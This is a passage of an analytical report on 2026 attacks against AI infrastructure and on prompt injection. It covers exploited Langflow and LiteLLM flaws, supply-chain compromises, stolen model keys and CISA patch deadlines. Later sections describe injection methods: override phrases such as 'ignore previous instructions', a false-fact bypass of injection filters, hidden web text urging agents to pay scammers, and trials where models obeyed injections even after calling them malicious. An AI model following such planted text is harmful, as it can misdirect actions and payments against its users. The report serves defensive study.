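
### Exploitation in the first half of 2026

According to Garrity's study, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its KEV list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. This share was down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%.

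The 1.4% isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 flaws date from earlier years and attackers may yet exploit flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the PDF edition of the study, groups the flaws by the time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation.

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
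|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

A team that waits for a CVE before acting is already late on the 116 flaws in the first row, which make up 23.43% of the total. The share was higher in 2025, at 28.93%. Another 148 flaws, or 30%, had been public for more than a year, so a team that looks only at this month's announcements would miss them.

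The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Garrity interprets this as a sign that attackers are moving faster. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was roughly 200, similar to 2024 and 2025, so the median could have fallen partly because attackers exploited fewer very old flaws. Either way, a patching schedule based on the 2025 median would allow too much time.

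Content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of the 495 flaws. AI products accounted for 28, or about 6%. These products included gateways, agents, workflow automation and tools for building models, such as LiteLLM, n8n, Ollama and Langflow. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws. The example company runs a gateway and a workflow server, two of the product types that attackers were already targeting. It can also check whether its own products are on the list, which is more useful than knowing the overall share of AI products.

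Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws so that defenders can fix them, had reported 23,019 findings. Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to these findings, and attackers had exploited one of those CVEs. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest".

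The figures fit that conclusion, but the evidence has limits. Garrity compares the 1.3% with the 1.4% for all flaws, but the 1.3% is the share of AI-discovered flaws that attackers have exploited, while the 1.4% is the number of flaws exploited in one period divided by the number published in it. Many of the AI-discovered flaws are also recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. And flaws that researchers disclose are weak evidence about those that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

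### Counting flaws in AI products

Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in the products of 50 AI vendors and puts "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2%. This is not a rate of confirmed attacks, because Expel's evidence of exploitation also includes proofs of concept, vendors' advisories and EPSS scores. An EPSS score is a prediction, so it isn't evidence that an attack has happened.

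Some of the exploit evidence Expel cites does not show an actual attack. For a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the only sign of exploitation listed is a demonstration on GitHub. For one in Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models, Expel cites a proof of concept and an EPSS score of 85%. Expel also profiles ten products in detail and counts exactly three flaws with exploit evidence in each of nine. This regularity suggests that the count partly reflects how many flaws Expel chose to profile.

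The data are more useful for showing where automated patching might fail. Expel checked whether three major vulnerability scanners could detect the leading flaws in each product. Coverage was complete for Langflow and Ollama but only 22% for Hugging Face's software. A company can't rank a flaw its scanner doesn't find, so the example company should keep its own inventory of AI software and versions.

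### From scores to deadlines

A patching team has to decide how soon to fix each flaw, and a score between 0 and 10 doesn't settle that. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to a decision. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a comparison of scoring systems, lists the usual questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain, whether attackers can reach the system, and how important the system is to the organisation's work.

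CISA based its new rules for federal agencies on this method. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, sets patching deadlines according to four questions:

- Exposure: can untrusted people reach the vulnerable system over a public network?
- KEV status: is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Automation: can an attacker automate every step of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Technical impact: would an attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

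Each question has two answers, so there are 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each. "Check" in the table means the agency must also examine the system for signs that attackers have already broken in.

| Status of flaw and system | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
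|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on KEV list, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on KEV list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On KEV list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| On KEV list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

The directive sets the deadline for fixing a flaw based on whether it is on the KEV list, whether the system is exposed, whether the attack can be automated and whether it gives total control. A KEV listing matters most, since it shortens the deadline to 14 days even when the flaw meets none of the other criteria. Impact alone doesn't shorten the deadline, so an agency can leave a flaw that gives total control until the next major upgrade if it meets none of the other criteria. But if the system is exposed and the attack can be automated and gives total control,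 the agency has three days to fix the flaw, even if nobody has ever exploited it.

The example company can apply the same table to its gateway. Suppose the missing login check lets anyone run code on the gateway, attackers could automate the attack, and the gateway is open to the internet. The company then has three days to fix the flaw, which isn't yet on the KEV list. If it takes the gateway off the public internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. If CISA then lists the flaw, the deadline returns to three days, and the company should also check for a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that deadlines are meant to change as the facts change.

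These rules greatly reduce the amount of urgent work. CISA found that only 1% of federal agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. But the deadlines are too recent for anyone to know whether agencies that follow the table suffer fewer break-ins. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the rules. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. Other companies can use the table voluntarily.

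The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch, or with those that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. A private company can catch some of the latter by also consulting VulnCheck's list. For an exposed flaw that gives attackers total control but is hard to exploit automatically, a listing would shorten the deadline from 14 days to three.

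The answers can also be hard to obtain. CISA says it publishes answers for every CVE to all the questions except exposure. Yet Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* says Vulnrichment, the CISA service that supplies them, covers fewer than half of all CVEs. Securin sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Each organisation must determine exposure itself, and it isn't always obvious. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief now at runZero, asks whether a system behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw in the firewall.

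Securin's deeper objection is that the table treats flaws one at a time, while attackers combine them. It describes one flaw in an exposed web server and another in an internal Windows system. Neither is on the KEV list and each could wait, but together they let an attacker on the internet take control of the company's whole network. A team using the table would have to look for such combinations separately.

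### Threats that have no CVE

All these tools depend on the CVE system, and some ordinary flaws are missing from it. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 public flaws that had a reserved CVE number but no published record, so tools that read the CVE list don't include them.

Many threats to AI systems will never have a CVE. A CVE can cover prompt injection when the fault is in a product, and Expel describes prompt injection as the most severe type of exploitation among the 50 CVEs it tracks for Claude's tools. But when the example company's support agent pays refunds without approval, the software is working as designed, and no supplier can issue a patch.

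EPSS and the KEV list therefore don't cover the refund agent. EPSS is also trained on attacks against the same products at many organisations, whereas the refund agent's permissions are specific to one company. The company could score its agent by hand using CVSS, but the score would measure only severity.

The directive's questions are more useful for the agent, although the deadlines were written for patches. The agent is exposed because anyone can email it. An attacker could send it thousands of messages with a simple script. The attacker would gain only partial control, but that could still be expensive if refunds have no limit. The remaining question is whether attackers already do this to real companies, and the company would have to look beyond any KEV list to answer it.

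## What have attackers exploited in the software and accounts behind AI systems?

Since 2025, attackers have repeatedly broken into the servers, packages and accounts around AI models, nearly always through weaknesses that any business software could have. Security companies collected much of the evidence with decoy servers, which show what flaws attackers use, how soon they arrive and what they look for. Because decoys can't show how many real companies lost anything, they are more useful for estimating the likelihood of an attack than the damage it would do.

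### Langflow servers

The best-documented target is Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and automated workflows. A Langflow server often stores keys to model providers, cloud accounts and databases, because the workflows need them to run. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity list 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had used by mid-August 2026. Only one was known to have been exploited before 2026.

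CISA had added six of the 12 vulnerabilities to its KEV list. The table compares CISA's dates with those on the list kept by VulnCheck, where the three researchers work.

| Flaw | Weakness | VulnCheck listing | CISA listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing login check | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
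| CVE-2025-34291 | No proper check on where a request comes from | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Access to other users' workflows | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of functions from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, an AI agent platform, 14 months before the July 2026 listing that some reports call the first for such a platform. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) reproduces CISA's name for the earlier entry, "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability". A company that relied on CISA's list alone would have learnt about two of the flaws roughly four and five months after VulnCheck listed them, and would not have learnt about the others at all.

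The attacks continued after August. On 1 September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on a thirteenth flaw. In mid-October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw.

The fastest documented attack came in March, after Langflow's developers published a warning about CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in. Sysdig, a cloud security company, put vulnerable decoys online within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attempt came 20 hours after the warning, before anyone had published a working exploit. Sysdig concludes that attackers worked out the method from the warning. One attacker then copied the settings and files where Langflow keeps passwords and keys.

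Attacks on the decoys came from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled four of them, and the other two may also have shared an operator. The evidence for rapid exploitation therefore comes from perhaps two operators, although a single attacker is enough to put an exposed server at risk.

Twenty hours is too short for most patching schedules. CISA's current rules give federal agencies three days to fix an exposed flaw of this kind. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that in March, under the older rules, agencies had until 8 April to fix the Langflow flaw. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days. A company that can't patch within hours needs other protection in the meantime, such as keeping the server off the public internet. Sysdig recommends software that detects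 suspicious behaviour on a running server. It also sells such software, but it is right that detection doesn't depend on knowing the flaw in advance.

Installing the first fixed version may not be enough either. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders read files on a Langflow server, including the secret key that signs its login tokens. The developers fixed it in version 1.7.1 and strengthened the same function in version 1.9.0, so the first fix was probably incomplete. CrowdSec counted 275 IP addresses attacking the flaw between 19 and 31 August. It advises users to replace the secret key after upgrading, because upgrading doesn't invalidate a key that someone has already copied.

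### What attackers did with Langflow

Two attackers on VulnCheck's decoys had different aims. One took control of a decoy on 20 May 2026, eight days after VulnCheck put it online. The attacker installed remote-access software and, on 30 May, ran a program that collected passwords and keys in about 20 seconds. A real company would have had ten days to notice the intruder before that theft.

The second attacker got into another decoy in April and began mining cryptocurrency on it in late May. In June the attacker turned off the server's security log, then used the machine to look for other targets. Cryptomining itself mainly wastes electricity and computing time. But the attacker also had enough control of the server to take its keys, so a company that found only the mining software would have to assume the keys were stolen.

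Reiter and colleagues recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on their Langflow decoys using three flaws. One automated script can account for thousands of attempts, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of attackers. But it suggests that attempts on an unpatched server on the public internet are continual, and that an attempt in any given year is closer to a certainty than to a rare event.

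Estimates of how many servers are at risk depend on what researchers count. ThaiCERT's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Langflow AI Development Platform Actively Exploited; Immediate Updates Recommended* cites a scan that found about 7,000 Langflow servers open to the internet. VulnCheck could identify only hundreds that were still vulnerable, and neither figure is a count of victims.

Spies may also have used Langflow to get into organisations. *Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* summarises research by Oasis Security on attackers who scanned more than 12,000 systems, then broke into a selected few in Egypt, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and India. They used five flaws, including CVE-2025-34291 in Langflow and CVE-2025-68613 in the workflow program n8n. The n8n flaw is the one whose severity score fell while its EPSS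 score rose.

Oasis found that the methods were consistent with those of MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran, but this does not prove that the group was responsible. The summary dates the start of the campaign to February 2025. This is probably a mistake for 2026, because the Langflow flaw became public only in late 2025, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* reports the first confirmed attacks on it on 23 January 2026. Langflow was one of several ways in, and the attackers were interested in the organisation rather than its AI.

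### Did attackers choose the most severe Langflow flaws?

Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, argues that attackers prefer flaws that are easy to use over those with the highest severity scores. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which watched one operator try two flaws on the same server in June 2026. The first (scored 9.9) let a logged-in user run another user's workflows. The second was the flaw from March (scored 9.3). The operator sent two requests using the first and about five waves of attacks using the second.

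The difference in effort makes sense because an attacker needed the long random identifier of someone else's workflow to use the flaw scored 9.9. The flaw scored 9.3 required neither a login nor an identifier, and on a server that one company runs for itself, it gave the attacker everything the 9.9 flaw could and more. Clark accepts that the 9.9 flaw is more dangerous on a hosted service with many customers. There, the service may confine a customer who runs code to a separate compartment, but the 9.9 flaw gives access to other customers' workflows and keys.

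However, the case is weak evidence against severity scores because it involves one operator and one server. The score of 9.9 is also in dispute. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw 8.4 in *CVE-2026-55255*, and so do Reiter and colleagues. By that score, the flaw the operator attacked most was also the more severe of the two. Two of the three flaws behind the 15,000 successful attempts on VulnCheck's decoys also score 9.8. Langflow's attackers did use severe flaws, but they chose ones they could reach without an account, and a team can check for that directly.

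### Gateways

In 2026 CISA listed three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway, which stores a company's keys to its model providers:

- May: an attacker without an account could read and change the gateway's database, according to Security.NL's *VS waarschuwt voor actief misbruik van SQL Injection-lek in LiteLLM*.
- June: any user with a valid gateway key, however few permissions it carried, could run commands on the server.
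- September: an attacker could invent a login token and the gateway would accept it, which might give access to the tools connected to it.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai exploited the June flaw without a key by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM relies on. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its list only in September, almost three months later. A team that ranked the two flaws separately in June could reasonably have treated the LiteLLM flaw as a risk only from its own staff, even though outsiders could exploit it too.

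CISA's listings show that someone attacked these gateways, but when CISA announced the May and June listings, nobody had published how many organisations the attackers reached or what they took. In August, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Microsoft had documented break-ins involving LiteLLM and two workflow and data programs, Kestra and RAGFlow. The attackers stole credentials, installed ways to get back in and mined cryptocurrency. A day later, the security company Wiz described sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI servers, based on 90 days of data from decoy systems.

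In ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, the security company Check Point describes two other serious LiteLLM flaws that could let a user with minimal permissions take over the gateway or capture its provider keys. The article mentions no attacks that used them, so they count as proofs of concept rather than observed attacks, but they still show what an intruder could expect to find. Check Point says both belong to "well understood classes of security error", such as missing permission checks.

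### Malicious packages

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 began with an attack on a security tool, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, a practitioner's account. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws. LiteLLM's automated release system always ran the latest version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one. This let the attackers steal the token that LiteLLM used to publish packages, and five days later they published the malicious releases. On 23 March the group also tampered with KICS, another security scanner, and with extensions on OpenVSX, a public registry of add-ons for code editors.

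None of this required a weakness in an AI model. LiteLLM was a good target because of the data its users keep alongside it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. That is about one domain for every 48 of the 119,000 downloads that PyPI counted, though some victims may be missing from the archive.

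Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* connects the LiteLLM breach to one at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. Outsiders then used knowledge from the Mercor breach to get into Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. The article attributes the LiteLLM breach to allegedly fake security credentials from another supplier. This conflicts with the Trivy timeline, which explains more specifically how the attackers obtained the publishing token.

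A second attack on LiteLLM followed on 21 October. The attacker used three LiteLLM engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval is a common defence against a stolen account, but the attacker also controlled the approver's account. The malicious version was available on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and for about two and a half hours as a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run.

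LiteLLM believes the attacker took the engineers' tokens from the logs of its own gateway, which was open to the public internet. It suspects a recently patched flaw but has not confirmed how the attacker got in. The company also found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that passes through the gateway, so a gateway that logs this text also stores a working token. This is the only step in the two LiteLLM attacks that depended on an AI product's behaviour, and the attacker still needed access to an exposed server first.

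Waiting three days before installing a new version, as PyPI suggests, would have avoided both the March and October packages, but it would not have protected anyone who downloaded the Docker image. Removing a malicious version is not enough, because the attacker may still hold every key that the affected machine could read. Ilyas Makari of the security company Aikido therefore advised users of the October version to replace their credentials even after updating.

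### Stolen access to models

Attackers value keys to AI models because they can use them immediately or sell them. Security researchers use the term "LLMjacking" for using someone else's paid access to AI models. Thieves get these keys from the same places as other credentials: the settings of an exposed workflow server, a gateway's database, or a programmer's machine that has installed a malicious package. Garrity thinks the attackers who took credentials from Langflow decoys were probably after access to services such as OpenAI and Claude.

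The October attack on LiteLLM is the clearest evidence that thieves use what they steal. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys and checking whether they gave access to models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In a few cases the attacker also listed the victim's user accounts and permissions, a step towards a wider break-in that may do more damage than the bill for model use. The malware also looked for login files belonging to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, although Socket, a company that analysed it, cautions that this shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove they obtained it.

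None of these observations shows how much the stolen access cost a victim. Wiz saw the attacker check for access to models but didn't measure how much the attacker then used, and thieves can't run up a bill on a decoy whose keys don't work. The $15,000 per incident in the earlier example of a hypothetical firm is therefore still an assumption.

A company can at least calculate the most that a thief could charge to a stolen key. If the provider enforces a daily spending limit, the charges can't exceed that limit multiplied by the number of days until someone cancels the key. In a hypothetical theft that lasts three days, a limit of $1,000 a day would cap the charges at $3,000, and a limit of $20,000 a day would cap them at $60,000. The calculation covers one key and leaves out the cost of investigating the theft, but it shows that the company's settings can affect the bill more than the thief's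 skill does.

### Business software from outside suppliers

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral showed that an AI developer's ordinary office software could be a way in for attackers. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. According to Inc. Russia, which relays the Washington Post's report, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to products that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents found routes through those products in less than 12 hours.

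The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems containing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how the test went. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

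Each has something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and to companies, and the news appeared within hours of Anthropic's first filing to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings at the Post's request. He called the discovery serious and said that Anthropic could have done better with its outside suppliers. Anthropic confirms both the access and the route, so the disputed points don't affect the main fact.

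The intrusion was a security test, not a criminal attack, so it should not be counted as observed exploitation, but it helps estimate how hard such an attack would be. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes a similar test in July, when three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in under 72 hours. They started from its public developer forum and reached its internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI use and received a $6,500 reward. If criminals can work as cheaply, more companies become worth attacking, though neither test shows how many criminals are trying.

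TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* quotes security researchers who saw the Cathedral case as a lapse in basic security around third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Cathedral used AI to find the weaknesses faster, but they were in sales and administrative software.

### Ordinary weaknesses and AI-specific ones

The British government study's test can be used to sort these cases. Under that test, a weakness is specific to AI only if it would not exist without the AI.

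| Case | How the intruder got in | What the intruder obtained | AI-specific weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow servers, 2025 to 2026 | Exposed servers with missing checks or code injection | Credentials and computing power, mostly as seen on decoys | No |
| LiteLLM gateways, May to September 2026 | Missing or faulty checks on users and their input | Credentials and computing power in the cases that Microsoft documented | No |
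| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | Data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | No |
| LiteLLM packages, October 2026 | Tokens probably stolen from the logs of an exposed gateway | Cloud keys, which the attacker tested for access to models | In part |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 (test) | Flaws in suppliers' software | Internal messages, salaries and contact details | No |

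Four of the five needed nothing specific to AI, and the fifth needed something specific to AI only if one of the stolen tokens reached the logs through Claude Code. The 12 exploited Langflow flaws are also kinds of error that programmers knew long before language models. Four involve injecting code, two are missing login checks, and two let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The other four are an origin-checking error, an authorisation bypass, the use of untrusted functions and a leak of sensitive information.

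AI still affects how likely and how damaging these attacks are. Reiter and colleagues note that Langflow's makers designed it so that users could share workflows over the internet, which makes exposed servers more common. They also say that many AI products are new and neglect basic security. Sysdig says that data science teams often install Langflow outside the company's normal patching routine. A missing login check on such a server can do more damage than the same mistake elsewhere because of the keys stored there. This puts the example company's gateway and workflow server near the top of the list.

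A large dataset of AI incidents sorted by cause would be a better test than five cases and one product's flaws. OWASP has 6,639 records, but its categories don't separate causes clearly enough for this. Its supply chain entry, for example, combines tampered models with tampered packages. VulnCheck's list of 28 exploited flaws in AI products underrepresents threats specific to AI, because many of them never get a CVE.

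The way researchers collect evidence is also more likely to pick up ordinary weaknesses. A decoy Langflow server records attempts to run code on it, but it has no customers, support inbox or power to pay refunds. Decoy servers like this would not record a persuasive email sent to a real company's support agent.

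## How much prompt injection happens outside the laboratory?

Decoy servers reveal little about prompt injection, so researchers have searched the public web for text written to manipulate AI models. They have found thousands of examples, but most are pranks, self-promotion or attempts by website owners to deter AI tools that copy their content. Confirmed damage is much rarer. In the two best-documented criminal cases of 2026, attackers took cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 and tampered with a popular coding assistant. OWASP's voters still rank prompt injection first, much higher than a ranking based on observed attacks would.

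### Why models mistake data for instructions

Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026) that a language model receives commands and data in a single stream, with no built-in marker for the developer's instructions. Developers can put labels or punctuation around an email to show that it is data. The model infers what those marks mean from patterns it learned in training, whereas an ordinary program would apply strict rules to them. An attacker can put imitation marks in an email, and the model may treat the text after them as a new instruction.

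The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that model makers now train their models to spot hidden instructions such as "ignore your task", and that these defences work well against that kind of attack. In July 2026, researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft published a way round them, which they call agent data injection. The attacker plants a false fact instead of an instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has nothing to detect. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote a product review that reused the hidden ID number of a real button, and an agent trying to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now" instead. The fake data could fool the model even with the wrong punctuation, such as a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign.

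The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint describes a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. If the example company's support agent couldn't issue refunds, an injection might produce nothing worse than a bad summary. In a consumer survey by Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% had already given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

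### Instructions on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. The researchers searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about the subject, so two reviewers checked the results, partly in groups of near-identical cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

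Searches of Censys and Shodan, two databases built by scanning for machines connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Because the researchers searched those databases specifically for injection phrases, only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are.

The researchers then sorted the injections by apparent aim. Some had more than one, so the table's rows add up to more than 15,387.

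| Apparent aim | Researchers' label | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | Offensive | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | Defensive | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Detect AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, website or person | Offensive | 1,521 | 1,257 |
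| Steal secrets or the system's own instructions | Offensive | 13 | 10 |

By these labels, hostile injections outnumber protective ones, but the "offensive" label is broad. The most common text, which appears 3,504 times, instructs the model to return random numbers. Website operators themselves placed 78% of all injections, and Khodayari and colleagues think that much of the disruptive text targets programs that copy websites' content. Feeding nonsense to such a program may annoy an AI company, but few security teams would spend money to stop it.

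The most dangerous kinds were rare. The researchers found 157 injections containing commands, such as an order to delete a database, and 13 that tried to extract secrets. Together these make up at most 1.1% of the total.

Counting injections also overstates how many people write them. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the cases, and one operator can repeat a template across a site. For example, one of the most widely deployed patterns, according to Sewani, is a hidden line that directs an AI's users to the website's own address and ends with "Stop here". But Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same ending 1,262 times, all on a single host.

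### How often models obeyed

To test whether these texts work, the researchers picked 100 of them at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. A reviewer checked every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
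|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think this is because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its author hid an instruction, such as code that makes the text invisible. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors.

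Some of the rates are also low because HTML code and full server responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an attacker's instructions. But these failures probably don't explain the whole difference. Snapshots caused few failures and still had a rate of 1.1%, and leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

Models didn't always resist the attacks they noticed. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

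None of these trials gave the model tools, so the 8% measures only how often its summaries were altered. It could overstate the risk to a company, because most of the texts contained harmless requests, which a model might be more likely to follow than an instruction to make a payment. It could also understate the risk, because few of the people who wrote the texts had tried hard to get past a model's defences.

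### Is malicious injection growing?

Google published its own scan in April 2026, also using Common Crawl, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Its staff searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to improve search rankings, and instructions for AI tools to stay away. One website contained text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

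Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year, but the figure compares only two points in time. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. Sewani lists ten injections from live websites, including one with full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal and one with a command to delete what may be a backup folder. Others look much less serious. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows". A third is an attempt to obtain an API key, but it includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle.

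Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and that in every case "a real-world action executes". The first claim is better supported, because Sewani identifies no agent that followed the injected instructions and no victim. Sewani also takes the reuse of templates across websites as a sign of organised tools, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), which compares the two reports, says neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Reused templates are weak evidence of organised crime, since they are just as common among the mostly harmless injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data.

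Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more determined attempt in December 2025. A page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The attacker had shrunk some of the text to zero size, moved some off the screen and encoded some so that it appeared only after the page loaded. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI advertising check, but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding. Because it has little information about which injections work, it rates their severity by what the attacker wanted, so an attempt that every model ignores can still count as critical.

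Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest criminal campaign in these reports. Scammers built websites for software that programmers might search for, and hid text in them telling AI agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. They also raised the sites' search rankings so that agents looking for help would be more likely to find them. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be meant to stay within agents' spending limits.

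The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount the website requested, so nobody has shown that an agent paid. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone ranking threats who counted this entry as a theft would be treating an attempt as a success.

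### Confirmed attacks

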